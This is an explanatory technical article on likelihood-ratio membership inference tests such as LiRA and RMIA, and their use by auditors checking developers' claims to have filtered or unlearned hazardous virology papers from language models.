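# Likelihood-ratio membership tests for auditing memorisation and unlearning of hazardous data

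## What an auditor of hazardous training data wants to know

A likelihood-ratio membership test is a statistical test of whether a particular document was in a machine-learning model's training data. The tester computes a score for the document from the model, usually a measure of how well the model predicts it, and compares that score with scores from other models, some trained with the document and some without it. Privacy researchers developed these tests, mostly under the name of membership inference attacks, to find out whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on. An auditor could use the same tests to check a developer's claims about hazardous documents, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens.

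Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new language model, the numbers that make up the trained network, which anyone can then copy and modify. An auditor has the model and a list of 500 virology papers, which the developer says have left no trace in it. One of the papers describes the mutations that appeared when H5N1 influenza spread through the air between mammals. The developer may have filtered the papers out before training, or it may have trained on them and then run an unlearning procedure, which alters a trained model to remove the effect of chosen documents.

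Some developers say they have filtered hazardous data out of their training sets. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered out certain harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data when pre-training these two open-weight language models, the stage in which a model first learns from general text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI used filters it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut differs from filtering for an auditor, because part of each dataset remained in the training data. Developers have also excluded data from models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite the protein model ESM3, whose training data excluded viral proteins, and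 the genome model Evo 2, whose training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, so it can matter a good deal whether the claim is true.

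Even when such a claim is honest, the filtering it describes can miss a paper. In a typical process, described in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer removes those above a threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step that takes less compute, in which only documents containing two or more words from a blocklist go on to the classifier. A paper that scores just under the threshold stays in the training data. A second copy of a paper in an odd format might also stay in, as might a review article that reprints the paper's main table.

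It is also unclear which papers belong on the list. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the co-authors of Bloomfield and colleagues, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose meaningful risks, so that some developers make their best guess. Her group's own proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- BDL-0 takes in the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
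- BDL-1 is data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- BDL-2 concerns viral families that could cause pandemics in animals, and traits such as host range and the ability to cross between species.
- BDL-3 concerns families likely to infect humans, and their transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures.
- BDL-4 is data on variants with more transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than the known wild types, from families likely to cause human pandemics.

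Bloomfield and colleagues call the example data types preliminary. The levels sort data by what a model could learn from them, but a membership test checks one document at a time, whatever its subject. So someone has to list the documents in a category before testing can start.

### Three questions in one claim

The claim that a set of papers has "left no trace" in a model conflates three questions. The membership question is whether a given document was in the training data. The influence question is whether training on that document still has any effect on the model after unlearning. The capability question is whether the model can supply the dangerous content, regardless of where it learned it.

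Membership means that a document was in the training data. A developer with complete records could look this up, and the auditor needs a test only because the records are missing, private or unreliable. Influence is harder to assess because it requires a comparison with the model the developer would have had without using the document, and that model may not exist. Most people worried about pathogens ultimately care about capability, which is defined without reference to any particular document.

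Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. In their example, a developer can remove a specific scientific paper on designing novel viruses from the dataset and retrain, but cannot remove "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" this way, because that is a pattern a model may learn from many documents. They separate the targeted removal of training data from the targeted suppression of outputs, and observe that "unlearning" is now used for both in generative models. A developer who says that it "unlearned the virology papers" may therefore mean that the papers no longer influence the model or that the model no longer has a capability, or may not have decided which. The auditor has to find out before choosing a test, because whether a document was in the training data does not determine whether the model has the related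 capability.

The usual public measure of hazardous capability is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers this set of multiple-choice questions (3,668 in the published 2024 version) as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A WMDP score is evidence about capability, but it does not measure whether a given paper was in the training data or whether its influence remains.

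### The membership game

Researchers define membership testing as a game between a challenger, who knows whether an example was in the training data, and a tester, who has to guess. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some large population of examples and trains a model on it.
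2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example out of the training set, which makes it a member. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same population, one that is not in the training set, which makes it a non-member.
3. The challenger shows the tester the example and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The tester, who may query the model and draw further examples from the population, guesses heads or tails.

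Guessing without using the model will be right half the time, so a test is useful only to the extent that it does better. The tester is also allowed to draw further examples, which makes it possible to train the reference models that LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, depends on.

In practice, a test gives the example a score, and the tester guesses "member" when the score is above a threshold τ. Raising τ lowers the risk of calling a non-member a member but raises the risk of missing a member, so the choice of τ depends on which mistake matters more.

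In a real audit, no challenger has flipped a coin to decide whether the H5N1 paper goes into the training data, and the only party likely to know whether it is there is the one whose claim is in doubt. The game lets the auditor measure how well a test performs on examples whose membership somebody does know. The auditor then applies those results to the paper, assuming that the examples were similar enough to it.

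That assumption needs care here because the tests, the game and nearly all of the evidence come from privacy research on harmless data. Carlini and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as their running example, a standard collection of small labelled photographs that they describe as not sensitive. The stakes also differ. Reliably identifying even a few people in a medical dataset is itself a breach of privacy. A reliable hit on one of the 500 virology papers would usefully refute a claim to have filtered out all of them, but it is not itself the harm that an auditor of hazardous data fears.

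### Counting the two kinds of mistake

To grade a test, one plays the game many times and counts. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loose | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

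The true positive rate (TPR), also called the power of the test, is the share of members that the test flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. In an audit, a false positive means wrongly accusing a developer of having used a paper. The strict threshold flags only one in a thousand non-members, but it misses 950 of the 1,000 members.

Neither rate depends on the proportion of tested documents that are members. Carlini and colleagues prefer these two rates because that proportion is often unknown, as it would be for the developer's 500 papers.

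The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very loose. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an AUC of about 0.61. That figure combines results at strict and loose thresholds, but only the strict results would be much use to somebody about to make an accusation.

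### Memorisation in two senses

A membership test can work only if training on a document leaves some mark on the model. This mark is usually called memorisation, a word with at least two meanings that an auditor needs to keep apart. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) defines both precisely.

Counterfactual memorisation is the measurable effect of one example on the model. Take a score h between 0 and 1, for instance the average probability that the model gives to the correct next word of document x. Then

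memorisation of x = (expected h on x when x is in the training set) − (expected h on x when another document x′ takes its place)

The expectations are taken over the rest of the training set, the choice of x′ and the randomness of training. If models trained on the H5N1 paper assign its words an average probability of 0.34, and models trained on some other document in its place assign them 0.30, the counterfactual memorisation of the paper is 0.04. This quantity compares two families of models, so it is not a property of any single model, and a likelihood-ratio test is built on such a comparison.

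Extraction is the ability to get the text out of the model. The questioner knows the document's opening and tries to recover its continuation. They may send the model any number of prompts, adjusting them along the way, and then submit a list of at most m candidates. The attempt succeeds if the true continuation is on the list. Che and colleagues judge success against a baseline, which is the best that m guesses could do without the model. If there are 1,000 equally likely continuations, ten guesses succeed 1% of the time without the model. The baseline also includes whatever a guesser could work out from the rest of the training corpus, so this does not count as a leak of the document. This matters for science, where the same finding tends to appear in the abstract, in a later review and in a dozen papers that cite it.

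The two senses suit people in different positions. An auditor already has the paper and can check the probability the model gives each word, whereas someone who wants to misuse the model is still trying to get the text. The two measures can also disagree. If a hundred other training documents contain the same paragraph, replacing one of them will hardly change the model's score, but the model may well recite the paragraph when prompted.

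### Unlearning and the model it should match

When the developer admits to having trained on the papers, the auditor no longer needs to establish membership and turns to the question of influence. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The training data divide into a forget set, the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. An unlearning procedure takes the trained weights and the forget set, often with other information such as the retain set, and produces new weights. It should take less computation than training again, leave the model about as accurate as before, and produce a result similar to the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

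The retrained model is the standard because the forget set cannot have influenced it. But developers hope to avoid paying for retraining, and Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Most unlearning procedures for large networks are therefore heuristic, meaning they have no mathematical bound on how far the result may be from a retrained model, so somebody has to check them by experiment.

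Comparing weights reveals little about whether an unlearned model is similar to one retrained without the forget set, because two training runs on identical data can end in quite different weights, and two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Researchers usually compare outputs instead, often with a membership test. The challenger now shows the tester an unlearned model and an example that comes either from the forget set or from outside the training data. If unlearned and retrained models had exactly the same distribution, even the best possible tester could only guess where the example came from.

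In the privacy setting, the forget set is by definition part of the training data, because a person asks for the deletion of records that the model learned from. Work on hazardous knowledge often uses the term more loosely. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues built their forget set from PubMed papers used to write the WMDP questions, a corpus that O'Brien and colleagues put at 24,453 documents. They aimed to remove a whole area of hazardous knowledge using a limited sample of it, and their method doesn't require the model to have trained on those papers. If the model never trained on a paper, there is no influence to remove, so the removal can't be sensibly graded.

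The retrained model is also hard to specify, because deleting a subject, unlike deleting a single virology paper, does not define which documents to leave out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that any boundary can be too narrow, leaving in documents with much the same content, or too wide, removing a great deal that nobody meant to lose. An auditor who wants to test unlearning against a retrained model must first get the developer to commit to a list of documents.

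## How the test compares a model with reference models

The simplest membership test uses only the target model. The auditor computes the model's loss on the H5N1 paper and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so members have lower losses than non-members on average. But documents also differ in how predictable they are, and that difference is often larger than the effect of training.

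In an invented example, a paragraph of standard laboratory safety instructions has a loss of 1.5 in a model that never trained on it and 1.4 in a model that did. A table of mutations has a loss of 4.0 in a model that never trained on it and 3.2 in one that did. Any loss threshold high enough to flag the table if the model trained on it will also flag the safety instructions even if the model did not train on them.

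Carlini and colleagues tried the single-threshold test on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, and it guessed correctly about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should be most likely, only 48% were members. Every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. A high loss was therefore good evidence against membership, but an auditor who hopes to refute a filtering claim needs evidence for membership, which a very low loss did not provide.

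### Easy, hard, typical and outlying examples

To see how examples differ, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded their losses on individual images. For each of four images, they plotted one histogram of the losses from models that trained on the image and another of the losses from models that did not. The four images differ in two respects. An image is an inlier if its loss is low even in models that did not train on it, and an outlier if its loss in those models is high. It is easy to fit if training on it makes the loss very low, and hard to fit if the loss stays higher. The table adds an invented text example for each case.

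| | Inlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to fit | Low loss without training, very low with it (a stock safety notice) | High loss without training, very low with it (a short, odd sentence) |
| Hard to fit | Low loss without training, and training helps little (ordinary prose on a familiar subject) | High loss without training, still fairly high with it (a long table of measurements) |

A membership test is most likely to succeed on the easy outlier, because that example's two histograms are far apart. Training has less room to lower the loss on an inlier, and the histograms may overlap so much that no threshold separates them.

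Unusual examples tend to be easier to detect. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 to the training set and measured the separation between the two groups of models on each image, as the difference in mean score divided by the sum of the standard deviations. The separation was mostly near zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, somewhat higher for similar images from another collection, and much higher for images with deliberately random labels. Hazardous papers may not be as easy to detect as these outliers, because a virology paper may be quite ordinary in a training set that contains thousands of others on influenza.

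The remedy is to compare the model's loss on each example with the loss expected for that example. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that does this, and Carlini and colleagues name it as the most direct influence on LiRA. The test subtracts the target's loss from a calibration term for the example, which is roughly the loss expected from models that had not trained on it. The single-threshold test is the special case in which this term is the same for every example, as if all were equally difficult.

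### Two hypotheses and the best test between them

LiRA compares the target model f with two distributions of models. If the developer's training run were repeated many times, each time on a fresh training set from the same population, the models trained on the H5N1 paper would form the distribution Q_in, and those trained without it would form Q_out. The auditor has to decide which distribution f came from. The null hypothesis is that it came from Q_out, meaning that the paper was not in the training data.

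The likelihood ratio is

Λ(f) = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

where p is a probability density. A ratio of 10 means that training with the paper is ten times as likely to produce a model like f as training without it.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, explains why Λ is the right quantity to use. Among tests with a false positive rate no higher than a chosen limit, such as 0.1%, none has a higher true positive rate than a test that flags the paper whenever Λ exceeds a suitable threshold. Flagging the paper for a given model adds to the false positive rate in proportion to the model's density under Q_out, and to the true positive rate in proportion to its density under Q_in. A test therefore gains the most true positives within the limit by flagging the paper for the models with the highest ratio of Q_in density to Q_out density first.

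Even the optimal test will miss most members if training on the paper hardly changes the model, because the ratio is then close to 1 for nearly every f. The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly. The ratio is not the probability that the paper was a member, since that also depends on how likely membership was before the test.

### Replacing the model with one score

Nobody can compute the density of a neural network's weights under Q_in or Q_out, so Carlini and colleagues replace the model with one number, its loss on the example being tested. The auditor then needs only the distributions of that loss under Q_in and Q_out, and can estimate both by training reference models.

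The theoretical case for keeping only the loss comes from Sablayrolles and colleagues. They assume that training produces a set of weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L is the total loss on the training set and T measures how random training is. Applying Bayes' rule then gives

P(x was a member | θ) = average of σ( (τ(x) − ℓ(θ, x))/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)) )

Here ℓ(θ, x) is the target model's loss on x, and λ is the probability of membership before the test. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The calibration term τ(x) is the typical loss on x of models that did not train on it. The average is over the possible contents of the rest of the training set. Once the auditor knows τ(x), the weights θ affect the membership probability only through the loss, so on this argument an auditor with the weights can do no better than one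 who can only query the loss.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption about training. The exponential formula suits a procedure that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a finite number of often large steps. For that procedure, Suri and colleagues derive an optimal score that also depends on the gradient of the loss and its curvature around the trained weights. Their derivation assumes, among other things, that the loss is close to quadratic near the end of training and that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. A test built on it, the Inverse Hessian Attack, outperformed tests with reference models in simple settings.

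This matters for open-weight releases, where the auditor already has the weights. The evidence that the weights help in practice is mixed. When Carlini and colleagues added the size of the gradient to their test, the AUC improved but the true positive rate at low false positive rates did not. The size of the gradient is a much cruder use of the weights than the curvature calculation, so both findings can be right.

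Keeping a single score also discards information that a tester without the weights could collect. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, but LiRA's score uses only the correct label's probability. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, note that this is generally less effective than using the full set of probabilities. A tester could also query the model on something other than the example itself. Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Canary in a Coalmine*, altered each image slightly so that in-models and out-models would respond to it as differently as possible. On CIFAR-10 this raised the true positive rate from 17.8% to 22.0% at a false positive rate of 1%. When the test uses a single score, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees only that it is the best among tests that use that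 score.

### Fitting two bell curves

The auditor next needs the density of the score at the exact value the target model gives, even if that value is far from any the reference models produced. Counting reference models is too coarse for this. With 128 out-models, counting cannot resolve a false positive rate below 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, and an auditor about to accuse a developer would want a much lower rate. LiRA instead fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to each of the two groups of scores. A mean and a variance define each curve, so the auditor only has to estimate four numbers for each example.

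For image classifiers, neither the probability p of the correct label nor the loss −log p follows a bell curve. The probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and the values pile up at the ends. Carlini and colleagues therefore rescale it with the logit function:

φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose three models give the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Their losses are about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so close to zero that a Gaussian fitted to the losses would hardly separate them. Their logits are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, which are evenly spaced, and logits are unbounded in both directions. The logits were roughly Gaussian in the models that Carlini and colleagues trained, but no theorem guarantees this. When the correct label's probability is very close to 1, subtracting it from 1 in the logit calculation loses precision, so they add up the probabilities of all the other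 labels instead.

The logit rescaling and the Gaussian bell curves have to be used together. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels, a test with only per-example thresholds had a true positive rate of 7.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding the rescaling lowered this to 2.8%, and fitting bell curves to the rescaled scores raised it to 24.1%. Carlini and colleagues also tried several other scores on CIFAR-10. The resulting tests had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their true positive rates at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude.

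### The procedure

For a single document, the full test, which its inventors call the online version, runs as follows.

1. Draw a training set from data that resemble the developer's.
2. Train one model on that set with the document added and another with it removed, following the developer's recipe as closely as possible.
3. Record the score of each model on the document.
4. Repeat until there are enough in-models and out-models.
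5. Compute the mean and variance of the in-models' scores, μ_in and σ_in², and of the out-models' scores, μ_out and σ_out².
6. Compute the target model's score s on the document.
7. Divide the height of the in-curve at s by the height of the out-curve at s. This is the likelihood ratio, and the auditor flags the document if it exceeds the threshold.

For images, Carlini and colleagues also score mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture and combine the results, because the target model may have trained on those copies too.

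Training separate reference models for each document would be impractical. With 64 in-models and 64 out-models per document, the developer's 500 virology papers would require 64,000 training runs. Instead, the auditor pools all the documents and trains each of N reference models on a random half of the pool. Each paper is then in the training sets of about N/2 models, which serve as its in-models, and the remaining models serve as its out-models. The same model may be an in-model for the H5N1 paper and an out-model for another. Because every model is reused for every paper, 128 training runs can serve all 500 papers, and the number of runs needn't grow if more papers are added.

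Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used this design with language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They started from a pool of web texts twice the size of the intended training set and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so about 64 models were trained on each text.

Because the documents share reference models, each out-model for the H5N1 paper trains on about half of the other 499 papers. If several of those report the same mutations, the out-models' scores on the H5N1 paper will be close to the in-models' scores, and the test will have little power.

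### What changes for language models

A classifier makes one prediction about an image, but a language model predicts every token of a text in turn, a token being a word or part of a word. There is no single correct label whose probability the auditor could rescale. The usual score is the loss over the whole text, the average over its n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

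Members tend to have a lower loss, so the in-curve now lies to the left of the out-curve. The rest of the procedure is the same.

The logit step seems to matter much less here. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment on sentences from the WikiText-103 text collection, logit scaling alone changed nothing, and the Gaussian fit brought a small gain. Hayes and colleagues found that, on a model with 140 million parameters, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 using the loss and 0.576 using the model's logits averaged over the text. They therefore used the loss throughout and fitted the Gaussians to it directly.

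Averaging the loss over a whole text can also hide memorisation of a short passage that matters to an auditor. Suppose a virology paper has 8,000 tokens, and training on it lowers the loss mainly on a table of 200 tokens, by 1 on each. The average loss then falls by only about 0.025. The texts in Hayes and colleagues' experiments were much shorter, about 400 tokens on average, and their models handled at most 1,024 tokens at a time. An auditor testing full papers would have to decide how to split them and how to combine the ratios for the parts, which are not independent.

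### A worked ratio

The following numbers are invented. The auditor has trained 64 in-models and 64 out-models for the H5N1 paper. The mean loss on the paper is 2.90 for the out-models and 2.84 for the in-models, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The target model's loss on it is 2.80.

When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves simplifies to

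log Λ = [ (s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)² ] / (2σ²)

Putting in the numbers gives

log Λ = [ (2.80 − 2.90)² − (2.80 − 2.84)² ] / (2 × 0.05²) = (0.0100 − 0.0016) / 0.0050 = 1.68

and Λ = e^1.68, or about 5.4. A loss of 2.80 is about 5.4 times as likely from a model that trained on the paper as from one that did not.

A ratio of 5.4 is modest evidence of membership. It raises the probability from 50% to 84% if the auditor had thought membership as likely as not, but only from 1% to about 5% if the developer's records had already convinced the auditor that membership was unlikely.

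The same two curves show how a false positive budget works. The table divides the losses into bands and gives the share of models in each group whose loss falls in each band.

| Loss on the paper | In-models | Out-models | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.80 | 21.2% | 2.3% | 9.3 |
| 2.80 to 2.85 | 36.7% | 13.6% | 2.7 |
| 2.85 to 2.90 | 30.6% | 34.1% | 0.9 |
| Above 2.90 | 11.5% | 50.0% | 0.2 |

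An auditor who flags the paper only when the loss is below 2.80 would wrongly accuse 2.3% of developers who had not used it and catch 21% of those who had. Lowering the threshold to about 2.745 would reduce the false positive rate to 0.1%, but the auditor would then catch only 3% of those who had used the paper. No other test based on the loss could catch more at that false positive rate, because the two curves overlap too much.

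The result depends heavily on the standard deviations. If the means and the target's loss stay the same, the ratio falls to 1.5 when both standard deviations are 0.10 and rises to about 36,000 when both are 0.02. The test of Sablayrolles and colleagues, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, puts the threshold near the midpoint of the two means, here 2.87. It would treat all three cases alike, since the target's loss is 0.07 below the midpoint in each. LiRA's advantage comes from taking the spread into account. The figure of 36,000 should still be treated with caution, because it rests almost entirely on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape five standard deviations below the out-models' mean, where the auditor would not expect to find even one of 64 out-models.

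### The offline version

The online test requires in-models, so the auditor has to know which documents to test before training the reference models, and has to train new ones for each new list. Carlini and colleagues therefore also describe an offline version, which uses only out-models and can reuse them for any document they were not trained on. Wen and colleagues consider the offline version more realistic for a regulator that has to respond to complaints from many people. It also means the auditor does not have to train dozens of models on papers about dangerous pathogens.

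Without in-models, the auditor cannot compute a ratio, and instead uses a one-sided test of how unlikely the target's score would be if the document were a non-member. In the worked example, the target's loss is two standard deviations below the out-models' mean. About 2.3% of out-models would have a loss that low or lower, so the auditor would flag the paper at a false positive rate of 5% but not at 1%.

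The offline test does not estimate how far training on the document would have moved the score. Suppose another paper has the same out-models' mean as the H5N1 paper, 2.90, and the same loss in the target, 2.80, but is so hard to fit that its in-models have a mean of 2.89. The offline test gives both papers 2.3%. The online test gives a ratio of 5.4 for the H5N1 paper but only 1.5 for the other, because a loss of 2.80 on that paper would be nearly as unlikely if it were a member as if it were not. Over a long list, the offline test uses up some of its allowed false positives on documents like this one, whose losses are weak evidence of membership.

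Estimates of how much power the offline test loses vary widely. Carlini and colleagues report that its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online test's, at a false positive rate of 0.1% and with the same total number of reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found a far larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 10.3% to 3.3%. Their comparison favoured the online test, which used 256 reference models, while the offline test used only the 128 out-models among them. This probably explains little of the gap, because adding models beyond 64 brings only small gains. Wen and colleagues also saw a large drop on CIFAR-10, from 17.8% to 9.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, with the AUC falling from 0.74 to 0.55.

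The offline test does worst on models that fit their training data less closely. When Jebreel and Sánchez trained the classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting and started from a pretrained network, the online test detected 0.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the offline test detected 0.1%, no better than guessing. On a small language model, Hayes and colleagues found offline LiRA weaker than the offline form of RMIA, a rival ratio test that also compares the document with other texts. An auditor who chooses the offline version to avoid training on hazardous papers will probably miss more of the papers that the audited model was trained on.

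### What the approximations cost

LiRA has the same form as the Neyman–Pearson test but lacks its guarantee of optimality. It reduces each model to one score, replaces the true distributions with fitted normal distributions, uses a limited number of reference models, and relies on a guess at the developer's training recipe and data. Each of these approximations can make the computed ratio differ from the true one.

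The number of models matters because the auditor must estimate a small gap between two noisy averages. In the worked example the gap is 0.06. With 64 models in each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.009, but with four in each it is about 0.035, more than half the gap. The variances are even harder to estimate. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 models, the test works better with one variance for all members and one for all non-members, so that only the means are estimated separately for each example. With this change, 16 models did nearly as well as the best version of the test. Jebreel and Sánchez found that shared variances could also work better with 256 models, when the classifiers overfitted less.

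Adding more reference models eventually improves the test very little. For the 140-million-parameter language model, Hayes and colleagues report that going from 1 to 8 reference models raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, going from 8 to 64 raised it by a further 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%.

LiRA also assumes that the tester can imitate the developer. According to Zhu and colleagues, this usually means knowing the distribution of the training data, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. For image classifiers, moderate errors about the architecture or the algorithm have a limited effect on the test. When Carlini and colleagues tested a publicly available classifier with reference models of a somewhat different size, the true positive rate fell from 5% to 4%. Using the wrong optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, made almost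 no difference. Guessing wrongly how the developer had cropped and mirrored the images reduced the rate the most. These results don't show how a wrong guess would affect a test on a large language model, whose developer may have trained it in several stages on data that nobody outside the company has seen.

The reference models do not need to share any training examples with the target model. Carlini and colleagues found that the test worked as well with non-overlapping training sets as with overlapping ones when the target's and reference models' data came from the same population. When the data came from different populations, the test's true positive rate fell at low false positive rates.

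A mismatch between the training data of the target and reference models can also produce false accusations. Suppose the developer left out the H5N1 paper but trained on far more virology than the auditor's reference models did. The target model would then have a lower loss on the paper than the out-models. If its expected loss without the paper were 2.85 instead of the 2.90 that the auditor estimated, a threshold of 2.80 would give a false positive rate of 16%, not the 2.3% the auditor expected.

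## Cheaper tests with few or no purpose-trained reference models

Most of LiRA's cost comes from training the reference models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, note that Carlini and colleagues used between 64 and 256 of them. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, and 64 reference models at that price would cost at least $6.4 billion, which is too much to spend on checking a list of virology papers. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to estimate how a model would score a document it had not trained on. They have tested these methods almost entirely on harmless photographs, shopping records and ordinary text.

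### Subtracting the difficulty of a document

Difficulty calibration, which Watson, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, still uses out-models but needs only their average:

score(x) = (target's loss on x) − (mean loss of the out-models on x)

A low score is evidence of membership. For the H5N1 paper in the worked example, the score is 2.80 − 2.90 = −0.10. The test is the calibrated test of Sablayrolles and colleagues with a simple mean as the calibration term. It needs fewer reference models because a mean takes fewer models to estimate than a variance.

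The test treats a gap of 0.10 as equally strong evidence for every document, however much that document's loss varies between training runs. With a single threshold for the whole list, most false positives will therefore be documents whose loss varies a lot.

A related test in Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, partly accounts for the spread by counting how many out-models fit the example worse than the target does. It needs a fair number of models to work. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compared it with offline LiRA on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.01%. With 127 out-models, it found 4.8% of members and offline LiRA found 2.5%, but with one out-model, it found only 0.06% and offline LiRA found 0.54%.

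### Borrowing one public model

An auditor who cannot train any models might use a public one as the only reference:

score(x) = (target's loss on x) − (public model's loss on x) = (1/n) log [ p_public(x) / p_target(x) ]

The second form holds when both models split the text into the same n tokens. This ratio compares the probabilities that two models assign to one document. LiRA's ratio instead compares the probabilities of one score under two hypotheses, so a threshold for one ratio does not apply to the other.

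The test assumes that the public model is an out-model and that it is much like the target, and either or both assumptions can be wrong. If the public model also trained on the H5N1 paper, its expected loss is 2.84 instead of 2.90, and the score moves from −0.10 to −0.04. A well-known paper is likely to be in the training data of many public models. The auditor could choose a model whose developer filtered out hazardous biology, but the filtering will also have removed a lot of related virology. If the filtered model's loss on the paper is 3.10, the score is −0.30, and most of that reflects the difference in how much virology the two models were trained on.

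Differences between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can cause a larger error. Suppose both models give an entire paper the same probability, but the target's tokeniser splits it into 8,000 tokens and the public model's into 10,000. If the target's loss is 2.80 per token, the public model's is 2.24, and the gap of 0.56 has nothing to do with membership. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters removes this error, but does not correct for the difference in training data.

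LiRA's precision also depends on how closely the reference models' architecture matches the target's. When Bertran and colleagues ran the test with four mismatched reference models, small differences within one family of networks had little effect, but larger ones could greatly reduce precision. The results were worst when the reference models were simpler than the target, as they are likely to be when an auditor tests a frontier model.

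In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) tried to avoid contamination of the reference model in tests on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference, taken after a single training step, when it had been trained on almost no data. Later checkpoints worked less well, which they attribute to those checkpoints having been trained on more of the test documents.

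A reference model trained on almost no text is a poor guide to which documents are difficult. Averaged over seven kinds of text, the single-reference test had an AUC between 0.516 and 0.534, depending on the size of the target, and was never better than the target's plain loss. On papers from PubMed Central, a biomedical research archive and the experiment's closest match to the auditor's list, the test found between 0.4% and 0.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

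### Comparing the document with other documents

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, gets more out of each reference model by changing the null hypothesis. LiRA asks whether the developer trained with the document x or without it. RMIA supposes that some other document z took the place of x, and asks which of the two better explains the target model θ:

LR(x, z) = p(θ | x) / p(θ | z) = [ p(x | θ) / p(x) ] ÷ [ p(z | θ) / p(z) ]

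The second form comes from Bayes' rule, because the prior probability of the model, p(θ), appears on both sides and cancels. Here p(x | θ) is the probability the target gives to x, or to the correct label if x is an image, and p(x) is the average probability that the reference models give. The auditor repeats the comparison for many documents z that the target did not train on:

score(x) = share of documents z for which LR(x, z) ≥ γ

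With γ = 1, the score is the fraction of comparison papers with a lower ratio than the document. If the H5N1 paper has a higher ratio than 990 of 1,000 comparison papers, its score is 0.99, and flagging everything at or above that score gives a false positive rate of about 1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues mostly used γ = 2 and found that the exact value made little difference.

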